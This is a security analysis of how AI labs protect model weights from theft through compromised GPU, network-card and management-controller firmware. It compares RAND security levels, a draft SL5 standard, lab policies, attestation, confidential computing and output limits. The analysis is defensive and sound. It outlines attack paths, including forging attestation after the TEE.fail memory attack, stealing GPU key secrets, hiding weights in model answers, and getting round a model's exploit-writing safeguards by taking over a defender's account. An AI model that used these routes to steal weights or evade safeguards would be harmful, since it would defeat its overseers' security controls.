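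The model's findings are also harder to check on firmware. When Mythos Preview reported a memory bug in open-source software, Anthropic could compile the program with a tool that detects improper memory access and confirm the bug automatically. An outsider can't recompile closed firmware this way. They may need a simulator of the chip or a real GPU, and if the GPU stops responding, they have to work out why. If the model produced many false alarms, checking them would take a lot of expert time. Schneier on Security notes that the false-alarm rate of Mythos Preview's unfiltered output was unknown.

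Anthropic ran a thousand searches of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen bugs, including one that was 27 years old. That is more than an OC2 attacker's budget, but about 2% of an OC3 group's. If a similar search of GPU firmware cost ten times as much because of the extra testing, it would use about a fifth of the OC3 budget. The multiplier is a guess, and the search might find nothing useful, but computing costs alone are unlikely to keep such an attack out of OC3's reach.

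The attacker also needs a model that will do the work. In OpenAI's tests, its model Astra, with normal safeguards, completed 2.4% of requests for exploits that demonstrate a vulnerability. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access programme for security defenders, it completed 92%. A thief could try to take over a defender's account, much as outsiders used a contractor's login to reach Mythos Preview. A state could train its own model. Restrictions like these slow attackers down only until they can get a similar model elsewhere.

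### How far AI lowers the level of attacker

Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from those that put a hard barrier in its way. Models weaken the first kind much more, because they can work through tedious steps quickly and in large numbers.

Keeping firmware secret only makes it tedious to exploit, because an attacker can eventually work out what the code does. AI therefore probably lowers the capability needed to exploit GPU, NIC or DPU firmware, perhaps from OC4 to the strongest OC3 groups with unrestricted access to a model like Astra. Nobody has publicly shown that such a group could do it. The case is stronger for BMCs, because Moore already relied on language models to find flaws in them. OC2 attackers who can reach a management network may soon be able to exploit BMCs.

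AI may help attackers most with firmware bugs that the vendor has already fixed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known bugs in the Linux kernel. The model chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. A model that is good at reverse engineering could find a fixed bug in closed firmware by comparing the versions before and after the fix. A lab that waits months to update its firmware, perhaps to avoid taking servers offline, would then give less skilled attackers time to develop an exploit.

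A sound signature check is a much harder barrier. AI can't help an attacker guess a signing key, however many attempts they make. It could help them find a flaw in the signature check, but there may not be one. It could also help them break into the vendor, but that would still require a long, careful operation inside a well-defended company. AI is therefore unlikely to put altered GPU firmware or malicious vendor firmware within reach of OC3 attackers soon, although it could make both easier for states.

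AI can make firmware attacks easier without making thieves more likely to choose them, because it also makes other attacks easier. In OpenAI's internal tests, for example, Astra was given the source code of three programs that control what leaves a network, and it broke one of them. Suppose AI raises the chance of success from 5% to 30% for each of two easy routes, and from 30% to 50% for a firmware attack. The amount firmware adds to the total risk falls from about 27 percentage points to 24.5, because the other routes succeed more often.

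The effect could reverse as defenders use the same models. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more in the long run, after a difficult transition. Anthropic gave early access to major software companies and open-source developers, so widely used programs may improve first. NVIDIA can also search its own firmware for vulnerabilities using the source code, which most attackers lack. But if NVIDIA and other device makers fix their firmware more slowly than other developers fix ordinary software, firmware will become a more attractive target, especially for state groups at OC4.

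## What do security proposals for frontier labs ask for?

Criminal groups rarely need to attack firmware, so RAND's strictest firmware requirements appear at the security levels meant to stop states. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains more detailed draft requirements for the highest level.

### RAND's measures for firmware and hardware

RAND first mentions firmware at SL2, where a lab must install security updates on production systems, explicitly including firmware and microcode updates, within 21 days. SL3 shortens the deadline for critical updates to seven days. At both levels, a system that misses the deadline loses its access.

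These deadlines are hard to meet on GPU servers, because a firmware update usually requires a restart and a training run may occupy thousands of servers for weeks. The deadlines also start only when the vendor releases a fix, so they don't help against zero-days.

The table lists the main measures that affect device firmware. Each level also includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Measures that affect device firmware |
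|---|---|
| SL1 | Recent devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Firmware updates within 21 days on production systems; a review of each supplier's security |
| SL3 | Critical firmware updates within seven days; hardware only from vetted suppliers; no sharing of machines that hold weights |
| SL4 | Source-code audits of all hardware; confidential computing; limits on output that hardware enforces |
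| SL5 | Formal verification of critical hardware; very few trusted suppliers; frequent physical inspection of devices |

At SL3, a lab must buy hardware only from suppliers it has reviewed and found relatively secure. RAND suggests looking for reputable, independent companies and avoiding any accused of espionage. Most large American chip makers would probably pass. But SL3 also requires any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material to be about as secure as the lab. NVIDIA's firmware can reach the weights, so the second requirement seems to apply to NVIDIA. RAND does not explain how a customer would check the security of a company that large.

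From SL3 up, RAND also asks for independent security layers: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts only if it would hold after every other layer had failed completely. On a single GPU, memory isolation, link encryption and attestation would probably count as one layer because they all depend on the same firmware, so a lab at SL5 would have to find most of its eight layers elsewhere.

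At SL4, a lab stops relying on software assurances and general-purpose hardware at the points most critical to security. All hardware has to pass a source-code audit, and RAND adds that "Network cards and GPUs are currently a particularly large gap." This is RAND's most direct demand for firmware inspection, but RAND doesn't say who should carry out the audit, what would count as secure, or how the auditors would confirm that the source code matches the binary on the device. A lab would also need the vendor to share the code.

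SL4 includes confidential computing too, on conditions that go well beyond switching the feature on:

- The hardware has to resist physical attacks, which RAND noted that GPU versions did not do in 2024.
- The key that encrypts the weights has to be created inside the protected environment and stay there.
- The environment may run only signed, audited code, which may output nothing but the model's responses.

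The last condition would be hard to meet. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict security review because they depend on so much other software. A lab would have to either put great effort into securing them or write its own.

SL4 also limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The limit has to be physical, such as a low-bandwidth cable, and cover all network connections combined. RAND suggests a yearly total such as 5% of the size of the weights. For a two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or about three kilobytes a second.

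At SL5, a lab can keep its weights on a network with no outside connection. For models that serve users, RAND proposes a new device based on hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant machines that guard encryption keys. The device would run and fine-tune the model but have no way to output the weights. RAND wants the hardware to enforce these limits instead of relying only on signature checks, which malicious vendor firmware would pass.

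RAND knew of no such device in 2024. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also proposes hardware-enforced protection for weights where existing confidential computing is not secure enough, such as at highly sensitive national-security sites.

Formal verification, another SL5 measure, means proving mathematically that a design meets its specification. RAND asks for it only on hardware critical to the weights' security, such as the interface between the protected systems and the outside world. Such a proof is realistic for a small, simple chip but not for a whole GPU. Proving a chip's circuits correct also wouldn't show that its firmware is free of bugs.

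SL5 restricts suppliers much more than SL3 does. The lab has to develop hardware itself or buy it from companies that are recommended and continuously vetted by highly reliable sources. RAND's example of such a source is the national-security community, which could give labs a short list of trusted providers. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require that community's help.

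### Where RAND's experts disagreed

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, and disagreed only about details of SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, which would make auditing GPU firmware unnecessary. Others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation, in which case auditing firmware may be futile against the most capable states. RAND's top two levels make sense only if both views are wrong.

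The most controversial measures at these levels would make it harder for staff to work and collaborate. There was a "heated debate" over output limits, which supporters considered very useful and compatible with legitimate work, and opponents considered ineffective and very disruptive.

The 5% example shows why a commercial lab might object. At about four bytes per token, three kilobytes a second is roughly 800 tokens a second, shared among all the users of the protected systems. RAND allows those systems to be anything from a single device to a whole data centre. The limit would be far too low for a data centre serving the public, but it might be tolerable for one that runs a model only for internal research, if most of the output stayed inside.

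RAND's figures are also rough. At SL5, RAND allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave an isolated network. At that rate, a thief who had compressed a two-terabyte model to a quarter of its size could remove it in 10 months. RAND does require several people to approve every transfer, so the thief would have to deceive or recruit them.

The experts agreed strongly about confidential computing, which many of them independently named as the next important step for protecting weights. RAND did not consider it ready for production in mid-2024, however. The experts agreed less about which measures protect weights most, so a lab can't use RAND's lists to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on a firmware audit or on a better output limit.

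### The draft standard for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. Its technical group has about 100 members from AI labs, governments and data-centre companies. The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. This preliminary draft, version 0.1, covers only measures that take years to prepare.

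The proposal is intended mainly for a lab close to automating AI research. According to the proposal, such a lab will probably get more of a model's value from internal research than from selling access. This helps explain why the proposal can ask for a level of isolation that a public chatbot service could not accept.

The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's catalogue of security controls. The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in, and an overlay fills some of them and adds guidance. For example, one control requires organisations to protect start-up firmware but lets them choose which components to cover and which mechanisms to use. The SL5 overlay specifies AI accelerators as the components, and signature checks and protected storage as the mechanisms. A lab that already follows the catalogue can see what SL5 would change.

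The design keeps the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas within a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave is in a single building and runs only code that the lab has tested and signed. Hardware limits how much data can leave. Larger transfers have to use encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

Labs would write the requirements for accelerators into their purchase contracts:

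| Feature | What the accelerator has to do |
|---|---|
| Attestation | Prove its identity and firmware to a remote party without relying on the host |
| Memory isolation | Block the host from sensitive memory, under rules the host cannot override |
| Link encryption | Encrypt all data it sends to other accelerators |
| Firmware protection | Reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature, even if an attacker controls the host |
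| Code checks | Verify the signature on every program it runs |
| Tamper protection | Guard against physical attack wherever data is in plaintext |

Thiergart and colleagues consider firmware protection essential because firmware implements all the other security features. An attacker who could change the firmware could switch off memory isolation, attestation and encryption. But the requirement that firmware be signed stops only altered firmware.

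The standard does not require access to the source code of accelerator firmware, so on this point it is weaker than RAND's SL4. Instead, a lab tests a sample of accelerators before accepting them. It checks that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works, and that the device rejects unsigned firmware. These tests would catch a missing or broken feature, but would probably miss a backdoor that activates only when it receives a particular message.

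The standard also covers an attack in which a compromised host misuses approved code. The host can't run its own programs on the accelerator, but it may be able to choose the order in which approved ones run. Operations that are harmless alone might leak the weights when run in a certain sequence. The accelerator's firmware could prevent this by accepting only approved sequences, as a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does, but security would then depend even more on the firmware. Alternatively, the lab could combine the operations into larger programs and verify that these can't leak data in any order. The lab could do this without the vendor's help, but it would make the lab's software more complicated.

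Thiergart and colleagues identify several gaps in current products. On NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, memory isolation and code verification depend on the host processor's confidential-computing features, whereas the standard calls for the accelerator to control them itself. Vendors do not claim to protect against physical attacks. Current products also have no defence against harmful sequences of approved operations. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

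For the supply chain, the standard relies mostly on another NIST publication, SP 800-161. It asks labs to:

- keep an inventory of suppliers and assess them continuously
- pass security requirements on to subcontractors
- inspect critical hardware, with X-rays if necessary
- screen outside developers who work on critical components.

The last measure would directly target malicious vendor firmware, but it would require NVIDIA to let customers influence how it vets its engineers. Even a very large customer might struggle to get NVIDIA to agree.

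The standard also calls for several suppliers of critical components where feasible. It is stricter about links between buildings, where it requires two encryption devices in series, from different makers, so that a firmware flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. It has no equivalent rule for accelerators. Where there are too few suppliers, the lab has to compensate with other measures.

NICs, DPUs and BMCs get much less attention than accelerators, the only components the firmware requirements name. For the start-up checks of other components, Thiergart and colleagues point to existing frameworks such as the rules for US national-security systems, which require verification on every component that supports it. Some BMCs have no sound signature check, so they might be exempt. This is a weakness because the known firmware attacks on servers involve BMCs, not GPUs. The isolated network makes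 a BMC much harder to reach from outside, but it would not protect against an insider or a device compromised before delivery. Later versions of the standard could fill this gap.

### Which attackers the labs say they defend against

Public commitments from AI developers generally fall well short of SL5. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some developers have committed to securing their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, attackers RAND places at OC3, while others have made no public security commitments. The report also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

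The ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's policy of May 2025 covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, most insiders, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that single out Anthropic with new techniques, as well as insiders who work for a state or have unusually extensive access. The excluded attackers are the most likely to use a GPU firmware exploit.

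Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework recommended security in line with RAND's SL2 for models that could significantly help with weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework described types of control, such as access management and supply-chain security, without tying them to RAND's levels.

None of these 2025 policies set a specific requirement for device firmware. Google DeepMind's came closest, because RAND's description of SL4 includes source-code audits of GPUs and network cards. But Google DeepMind committed only to general alignment with RAND's levels, so it could still skip individual measures. All three companies revise their policies as their models improve, so these versions don't show what security they have now.

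OpenAI had addressed accelerators more directly in May 2024, in a list of six security measures for advanced AI. One was trusted computing for accelerators, in which GPUs would prove their identity and integrity, and weights would stay encrypted until they reached a GPU authorized to decrypt them. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues are asking for much the same thing. In NVIDIA's current design, the host's confidential virtual machine still decrypts the weights before they reach the GPU.

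Some of the labs' security leaders have taken part in the SL5 work. The draft standard's acknowledgements list Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer (CISO), OpenAI's CISO, and a former Google DeepMind CISO, with a note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. The labs are clearly interested in the subject, but this doesn't commit them to meeting the standard.

### Government requirements

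US government security rules already cover firmware to some extent. The NIST catalogue includes controls for verifying firmware updates and preventing unauthorised changes, and it says that such changes may indicate a sophisticated, targeted attack. These controls apply mainly to federal systems and to companies that agree to them in contracts, so they don't automatically cover a private lab's own weights.

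RAND uses some of the same rules as minimum standards. Its SL3 includes the measures in NIST SP 800-171, which covers contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information. SL4 adds controls equivalent to FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US programme for approving cloud services. RAND lists source-code audits of hardware separately, so meeting these government standards would not be enough for a lab to reach SL4.

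Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI systems it buys, covering risks including supply-chain weaknesses, tampering and theft. This could eventually lead to firmware requirements for labs that sell to the department, but the act leaves the detailed controls to the department and doesn't require labs to audit their GPUs.

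In March 2026 the NSA and allied agencies also published guidance on AI supply chains. It can influence what government customers ask for, but labs don't have to follow it.

### Whether to finish the basics or start on hardware

RAND generally advises a lab to put mature versions of one level's measures in place before investing in the next. Costs rise steeply from level to level, and better protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere.

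Thiergart and colleagues argue that some work must start now, because security features have to be part of a chip's design before the vendor sends it for manufacture. A lab that waits until the chips are on sale to state its requirements is too late to influence the design. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years.

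Suppose a lab expects to complete SL3 at the end of 2027, and a new accelerator takes three years from agreed requirements to delivery. If the lab waits until then to start discussing hardware, the chips arrive at the end of 2030, after the task force's target. If it starts in October 2026, they could arrive in late 2029.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because RAND makes an exception for labs that have to reach several levels within a few years. Such a lab may need to start the slowest measures while it is still working on the lower levels. The early work also mostly involves different people. Negotiating a chip contract involves hardware engineers and purchasing staff, while fixing login security involves the teams that run the lab's internal systems.

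The proposals conflict when firmware work and general security work need the same people. RAND's benchmark for SL3 is a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger, and for SL4 it is about 100 people. A small lab that assigned its best engineers to study GPU firmware could leave its cloud accounts poorly protected for another year. In that case RAND's general advice is better, because a stolen login is a much more likely route to the weights than compromised firmware.

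They also conflict when a lab isn't sure it will ever need SL5. Asking a vendor for security features costs little, but a custom chip or a shielded building is a large investment that may never be needed. Thiergart and colleagues describe the early work as preserving an option. The option is worth more to a lab that expects to automate AI research by 2028 than to one that expects to stay behind the frontier.

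Many safety policies are a poor fit for hardware because they tie new protections to what a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to adopt measures based on RAND's report "if and when" its models prove proficient at certain dangerous tasks. The developer promises protection first against non-state attackers and "eventually" against states. A lab can tighten access controls within weeks of a worrying test result, but a redesigned accelerator takes longer, so the lab would have to start the hardware work well before the result.

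For most frontier labs, it is sensible to include the standard's accelerator requirements in the next chip negotiation while keeping most security staff on SL2 and SL3 until those are complete. A single lab may not have enough influence to change a vendor's design. Several large customers would have a better chance if they asked for the same features, and a common list of requirements makes it easier for them to do so.

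## Which defences still work when firmware is compromised?

Redesigned accelerators are years away, so for now a lab has to work with the defences in today's hardware and those it can build around it. Signature checks, attestation and confidential computing all rely on firmware inside the device, and some kinds of compromise defeat them. Isolated networks, outside monitoring and limits on output don't rely on the GPU, so they can still work when its firmware is compromised, although a thief has ways around them too.

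### Signature checks at boot

An NVIDIA GPU loads its GSP firmware from files on the host's disk, so its signature check has to work even if a thief controls the host. Gu and colleagues traced this process on an H100. The driver copies the files into ordinary host memory and gives the Foundation Security Processor the location of the first piece of code. The processor makes its own copy of that code and verifies the copy's signature. If it verified the original before copying it, a thief could swap the code in between.

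Altered firmware fails this check unless the thief has the signing key or finds a flaw in the check itself. In February 2025, for example, Google researchers disclosed that AMD's server processors used an insecure method to verify microcode updates. Someone with administrator rights on the host could load forged microcode and undermine the isolation of confidential virtual machines. AMD fixed this with an update, but a flaw in a device's unchangeable boot code might last until the owner replaces the hardware. Ruiloba Portilla gives this as a reason to keep the root of trust small and simple.

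A thief may also be able to bring back an old bug by installing an old release, which still has a valid signature. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the usual remedy, rollback protection. The device keeps a minimum version number in secure memory and rejects any firmware below it. This works only if the vendor raises the number after fixing a serious bug. If the newest release turns out to be malicious, rollback protection may also prevent the device from going back to the clean one.

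### What attestation proves

Attestation compares fingerprints of the firmware that a GPU has loaded with NVIDIA's reference values. On an H100, according to Gu and colleagues, the lab's side of the process works as follows:

1. A verifier program in the lab's confidential virtual machine collects five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the last one, NVIDIA's root, with its own copy, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one.
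2. After checking the certificates, the verifier requests the GPU's report, checks its signature, and reads the driver and firmware versions from it.
3. It downloads the reference values for those versions, checks that they are genuine, and compares them with the fingerprints.
4. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state. A careful lab releases the key to the weights only now.

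Altered firmware normally fails at step 3. Exploited firmware and malicious vendor firmware pass, because a match shows only that the GPU loaded an official release, not that the release is safe or that nobody has exploited it since.

Checking more often helps only a little. Thiergart and colleagues ask for continuous attestation with logs that reveal tampering. Continuous attestation would catch a GPU that had restarted with different firmware, but probably not one that a thief had exploited since its last restart.

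A lab can be stricter than NVIDIA and accept only firmware versions it has tested itself. This would keep out a malicious release sent after the lab drew up its list, including one built for that lab alone. It wouldn't help if an approved version already contained the malicious code. It also leaves known bugs unpatched while the lab tests new versions.

NVIDIA's documentation also describes attestation for its network products, with roots of trust both inside and outside the chip. This attestation has the same limits as GPU attestation.

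### Why confidential computing depends on GPU firmware

In confidential mode, all the encryption keys come from the secret that the driver and the GSP agree on at start-up. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100. The copy engines, which move bulk data, use 32 of them, with separate keys for each engine, direction and privilege level. Each channel keeps counters that advance with every message, so the GPU rejects old ciphertext if the host sends it again. Once a program on the GPU has touched the protected region of memory, the hardware blocks it from writing anywhere else. After a reset, the SEC2 processor deletes the keys and wipes the memory before the host can see it.

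These measures are well designed against a hostile host, but a thief who controlled the GSP's firmware might be able to steal the weights without copying terabytes out of GPU memory. They could record the encrypted weights on the host as the model loaded, then extract the shared secret from each GPU and decrypt the recording. The secret is tiny compared with the weights, so an exploit that leaked only a little memory could be enough. Nobody has publicly demonstrated this attack, but it follows from the way the keys are derived.

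The weaknesses that Gu and colleagues did find are much less serious, and neither exposes the weights. Large transfers through the GSP take measurably longer than small ones, so their timing reveals something about their size. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so the host can tamper with the unprotected signals it sends when it has finished wiping memory. The researchers tested a single H100 in each virtual machine and reported their findings to NVIDIA.

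*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes Blackwell's encrypted links between GPUs, which help against someone who taps a link or compromises a switch. The GPU's firmware is still inside the protected area, so encrypting the links does not protect against an attacker who has compromised that firmware.

A planned feature called Trusted I/O could make that firmware even more important. It will let a GPU that passes attestation read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly, whereas all data now passes through the slower shared buffer. A thief who has compromised a GPU may then be able to read the virtual machine's memory as well as the GPU's own, so a lab that can tolerate the slower method has a security reason to keep it. Linux gained initial support for the necessary link encryption and device authentication in February 2026,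 but Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's driver 590 still uses the buffer on both Hopper and Blackwell.

### TEE.fail and forged attestation

NVIDIA's scheme also depends on the host processor, because the GPU has to be paired with a confidential virtual machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published TEE.fail, an attack on the host side.

The attacker fits a small device between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted data going in and out. The equipment costs under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack works because the processor's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. For data with few possible values, the researchers could build a dictionary that translates ciphertext back into plaintext (Intel, 2025). They used this to recover cryptographic keys, including some attestation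 keys from fully updated machines. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, and the attack takes three minutes, according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025).

A thief with an attestation key can make an ordinary virtual machine pass as a confidential one. The GPU's own attestation doesn't prevent this. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* explains that NVIDIA's reports aren't tied to a particular virtual machine, so a thief can combine a genuine report from a real GPU with a forged one from the host. The lab's key server then sends the decryption key to a machine whose memory the thief can read, and the thief gets the weights without compromising the GPU's firmware.

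AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation for this attack because its product isn't designed to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position. The lab therefore has to control who can open its servers.

The lab should also control which servers can receive keys. If the key server accepts any genuine Intel or AMD processor, a thief could extract an attestation key from a machine they bought themselves. They would still need a way to connect that machine to the key server, or to send the server forged reports. If the lab accepts only processors that it recorded at installation, the thief has to attack one of those. Fitting the device used in the attack normally requires shutting the server down, and an alert operator would investigate the outage.

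### Ascend-CC and leaving out the host

One response to attacks like TEE.fail is to stop trusting the host processor. *Ascend-CC* (Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, 2024) did this with Huawei's Ascend 910A, an AI accelerator, by modifying its firmware and software but not its hardware.

The lab sends its model to the accelerator in encrypted form. The accelerator removes the host's access to the memory involved before decrypting the model, and encrypts the results before restoring that access. It also checks the model's list of operations before running it, so that a hostile host can't add any. Excluding one-time set-up, the protection slowed an eight-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.028% and a much smaller model by 0.91%.

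TEE.fail would help a thief much less here, because the lab doesn't rely on attestation from the host. But the accelerator's firmware now controls when the host can access memory, and it includes a small version of the Linux kernel, which gives an attacker a fair amount of code to search for bugs. Dhar and colleagues trust any firmware signed by the manufacturer and exclude side channels, which are leaks through effects such as timing or power use. Their design protects weights well from a compromised host, but hardly at all from exploited or malicious firmware on the accelerator.

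So with either approach, the lab still has to trust the chip that does the computing. If that chip's firmware is compromised, the lab's remaining defences are those that stop the weights from leaving.

### Isolated networks and one-way links

An isolated network has no connection to the outside, so compromised firmware inside it can't send the weights out. Isolation also makes exploits harder to deliver, because the attacker first has to get something into the network. Malicious vendor firmware is easier to deliver, since the lab brings it in as an update, but it still can't send data out.

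Network isolation is not fully reliable. RAND cites a study by the security company ESET that identified 17 malicious toolsets, all suspected to be state-made, that had used USB devices to reach isolated networks over 15 years. Almost half could receive commands and send back responses. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks with automated testing had about 300 unintended communication events a year. An implant could stay dormant until one of these events gave it a connection.

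An implant could also use a covert channel, a way of signalling with equipment not intended for communication. Researchers have sent data as ultrasound from a computer's internal speakers and as radio signals from a disk cable. These channels are slow. At 1,000 bits a second, sending two terabytes would take about 500 years. RAND says many experts think side channels are also too slow to leak full weights, but warns that they can leak a key.

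A lab that needs regular transfers into an isolated network can use a one-way link, or data diode. The simplest version is a single optical fibre with a transmitter at the outside end and only a receiver at the inside end. Compromised firmware can't send anything back through it, because the inside end has no light source. This is a stronger guarantee than a software-enforced firewall rule, which other software can change.

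A one-way link into the lab's network lets the lab bring in code and training data without opening a way out for the weights. An outward link can send security logs to a monitor that an intruder can't reach, but it could also carry the weights. Most labs need at least one outward path, if only for results, so they need to watch that path and limit its speed.

### Monitoring from outside the server

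A monitor outside the server can see traffic that a compromised NIC or DPU hides from the host. For example, an optical splitter on the outgoing fibre can send a copy of the traffic to a separate machine without the server's cooperation. Encryption hides the content from the monitor but not the volume, so the lab can compare the bytes leaving an inference server with the number of tokens its billing system recorded, and investigate any large difference.

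Monitoring by itself doesn't stop a theft, so the lab has to react before the transfer finishes. On an open 10-gigabit link, it has less than half an hour. A thief can also copy the weights at 100 megabits a second, 1% of that link's capacity. This takes about 44 hours, but the traffic may look routine on a busy network.

The monitor has firmware too, and the Cisco firewall attacks showed that security devices can be targets. A monitor that only counts bytes is safer than one that interprets every packet, because it has less parsing code that attackers can exploit with malformed traffic. It should preferably come from a different vendor than the NIC, so that a single malicious update can't affect both.

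### How much a limit on output slows a thief

A hardware limit on output doesn't depend on detecting the theft. Thiergart and colleagues use it as the last defence when every other measure has failed.

An open link of 10 gigabits a second carries two terabytes (16 trillion bits) in about 27 minutes. Under RAND's suggested cap of 5% a year, or about 25 kilobits a second, a full copy takes 20 years. The table also shows the time for a copy compressed to a quarter of its size.

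| Outgoing speed | Full copy (2 terabytes) | Compressed copy (0.5 terabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second, a fast cluster network card | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 25 kilobits a second, the 5% cap | 20 years | 5 years |

These times assume that the thief uses the whole link and that the lab has only one site. More generally, the number of years is:

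T = *c* / (*k* × *f* × *n*)

Here *c* is the size of the thief's copy and *k* is the yearly cap at each site, both as fractions of the full weights. *f* is the share of the cap that the thief can use, and *n* is the number of sites they have compromised. If a lab runs the same model in ten data centres and gives each its own 5% cap, a thief inside all ten could send a different part of the compressed copy from each and finish in six months. The lab therefore has to set one cap for all its sites combined.

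### Objections to output limits

A public service would need a much looser cap. Suppose a lab's model produces 100,000 tokens a second at about four bytes each. That adds up to two terabytes, the size of one full copy of the weights, in 58 days, so a cap loose enough for the service would allow six copies to leave each year. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and say that a lab for which this isn't true needs other controls.

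The lab can reduce the traffic by keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the protected area and sending only the final answer. A looser cap is still better than none. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that a thief would still have to take over a substantial fraction of the outgoing traffic, which is hard to do unnoticed. In the example above, a thief who could use only 1% of the traffic would need almost 16 years to steal a full copy.

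A thief might hide the weights inside the model's answers, perhaps by slightly changing the choice of words. A lab could look for this by rerunning a random sample of requests on separate, trusted machines and comparing the answers. Ruiloba Portilla describes this technique as a way to verify claims about AI workloads. He notes that hardware doesn't always reproduce results exactly, which leaves some room for a thief to hide data in the differences.

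Compression is a more serious objection for a lab that can accept a tight cap. Five years is probably still long enough to make most stolen models obsolete, and the lab can base its cap on the smallest useful copy instead of the original. But a thief with enough control inside the network could use the lab's GPUs to train a small imitation of the model. An eight-billion-parameter imitation stored at 4 bits per parameter takes four gigabytes, which would pass through the 5% cap in about 15 days. It would be much weaker than the original, and the lab should notice the training run.

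A thief may not need all the weights. RAND lists the value of a partial copy as an open question. A thief who already had an earlier version of the model might need only the differences, which could be much smaller if the lab had only fine-tuned that version. The model's legitimate answers also have some value to a thief. The 5% cap allows about 25 billion tokens of text a year, which a rival could use to train a model that imitates the original.

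Some valuable secrets are so small that no practical bandwidth cap would keep a thief from sending them out. A 256-bit encryption key takes about a hundredth of a second to send at 25 kilobits a second. If the thief has already copied the encrypted weights from a storage system outside the protected area, that key is all they need to decrypt them. The lab therefore has to guard its encrypted copies too, or encrypt the weights inside the protected area with a different key. RAND warns in a separate report that algorithmic insights, the ideas behind a model, can also leak through low-bandwidth channels such as conversations and visible screens.

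A network limit also doesn't affect someone who carries out a drive. A drive that writes one gigabyte a second can hold a full copy of the weights after 33 minutes. Guards, disabled ports and a rule that nobody works alone make this harder. Thiergart and colleagues require physical media for transfers above the limit, so a lab that enforces a strict cap this way will also have legitimate drives coming and going. Encrypting those drives protects them only if the thief can't get the keys.

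The last objection is that the limiting device has its own firmware. If it is a programmable switch, a thief who compromises it can raise the limit. The best reply is to use a device that is too simple or too slow to exceed the cap. A serial cable running at 19,200 bits a second would stay below 25 kilobits a second. The thief could reprogram the sending end, but the receiver outside would still read at its own fixed speed. This is harder at higher speeds, where a lab may need two limiting devices from different makers in series, as Thiergart and colleagues require for encryption devices between buildings.

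Petrie and Aarne propose placing a separate processor on the accelerator's data path, where it can check and control what goes in and out without relying on the accelerator. They designed it mainly so that developers could prove what they were using their chips for, but it could also enforce an output limit. If it were built into new accelerators, they could take between 3.7 and 7.9 years to displace existing hardware. Modifying the NIC instead would be faster, but the limit would then depend on the NIC's firmware, which a thief might also attack.

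### Each defence against each kind of compromise

The table assumes that the thief has compromised a GPU's firmware, unless the row names another device.

| Defence | Exploited firmware | Altered firmware | Malicious vendor firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check at boot | Fails, though a restart clears the attack from memory | Works unless the thief has the key or finds a flaw in the check | Fails |
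| Rollback protection | Blocks old versions with known bugs, but not new bugs | Adds little | Fails, and may block a return to a clean version |
| Attestation | Fails | Usually works | Fails, unless the lab hasn't approved that release |
| Confidential computing | Fails | Works if the lab withholds its keys until the GPU passes attestation | Fails |
| Confidential computing, with only a NIC, DPU or BMC compromised | Works | Works | Works |
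| Ascend-CC's design, with the accelerator compromised | Fails | Works if the lab withholds its keys until the accelerator passes attestation | Fails |
| Isolated network | Works, apart from accidental connections, covert channels and removable media | The same | The same, though the code may arrive with its instructions built in |
| Inward one-way link | Blocks any reply over that link | The same | The same |
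| Monitoring outside the server | Catches large transfers, may miss slow ones | The same | The same, unless the monitor's vendor is also compromised |
| Hardware limit on output | Makes a full copy take years, but lets small secrets out | The same | The same, unless the limiting device's vendor is also compromised |

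## Is it acceptable to depend on one vendor's closed firmware?

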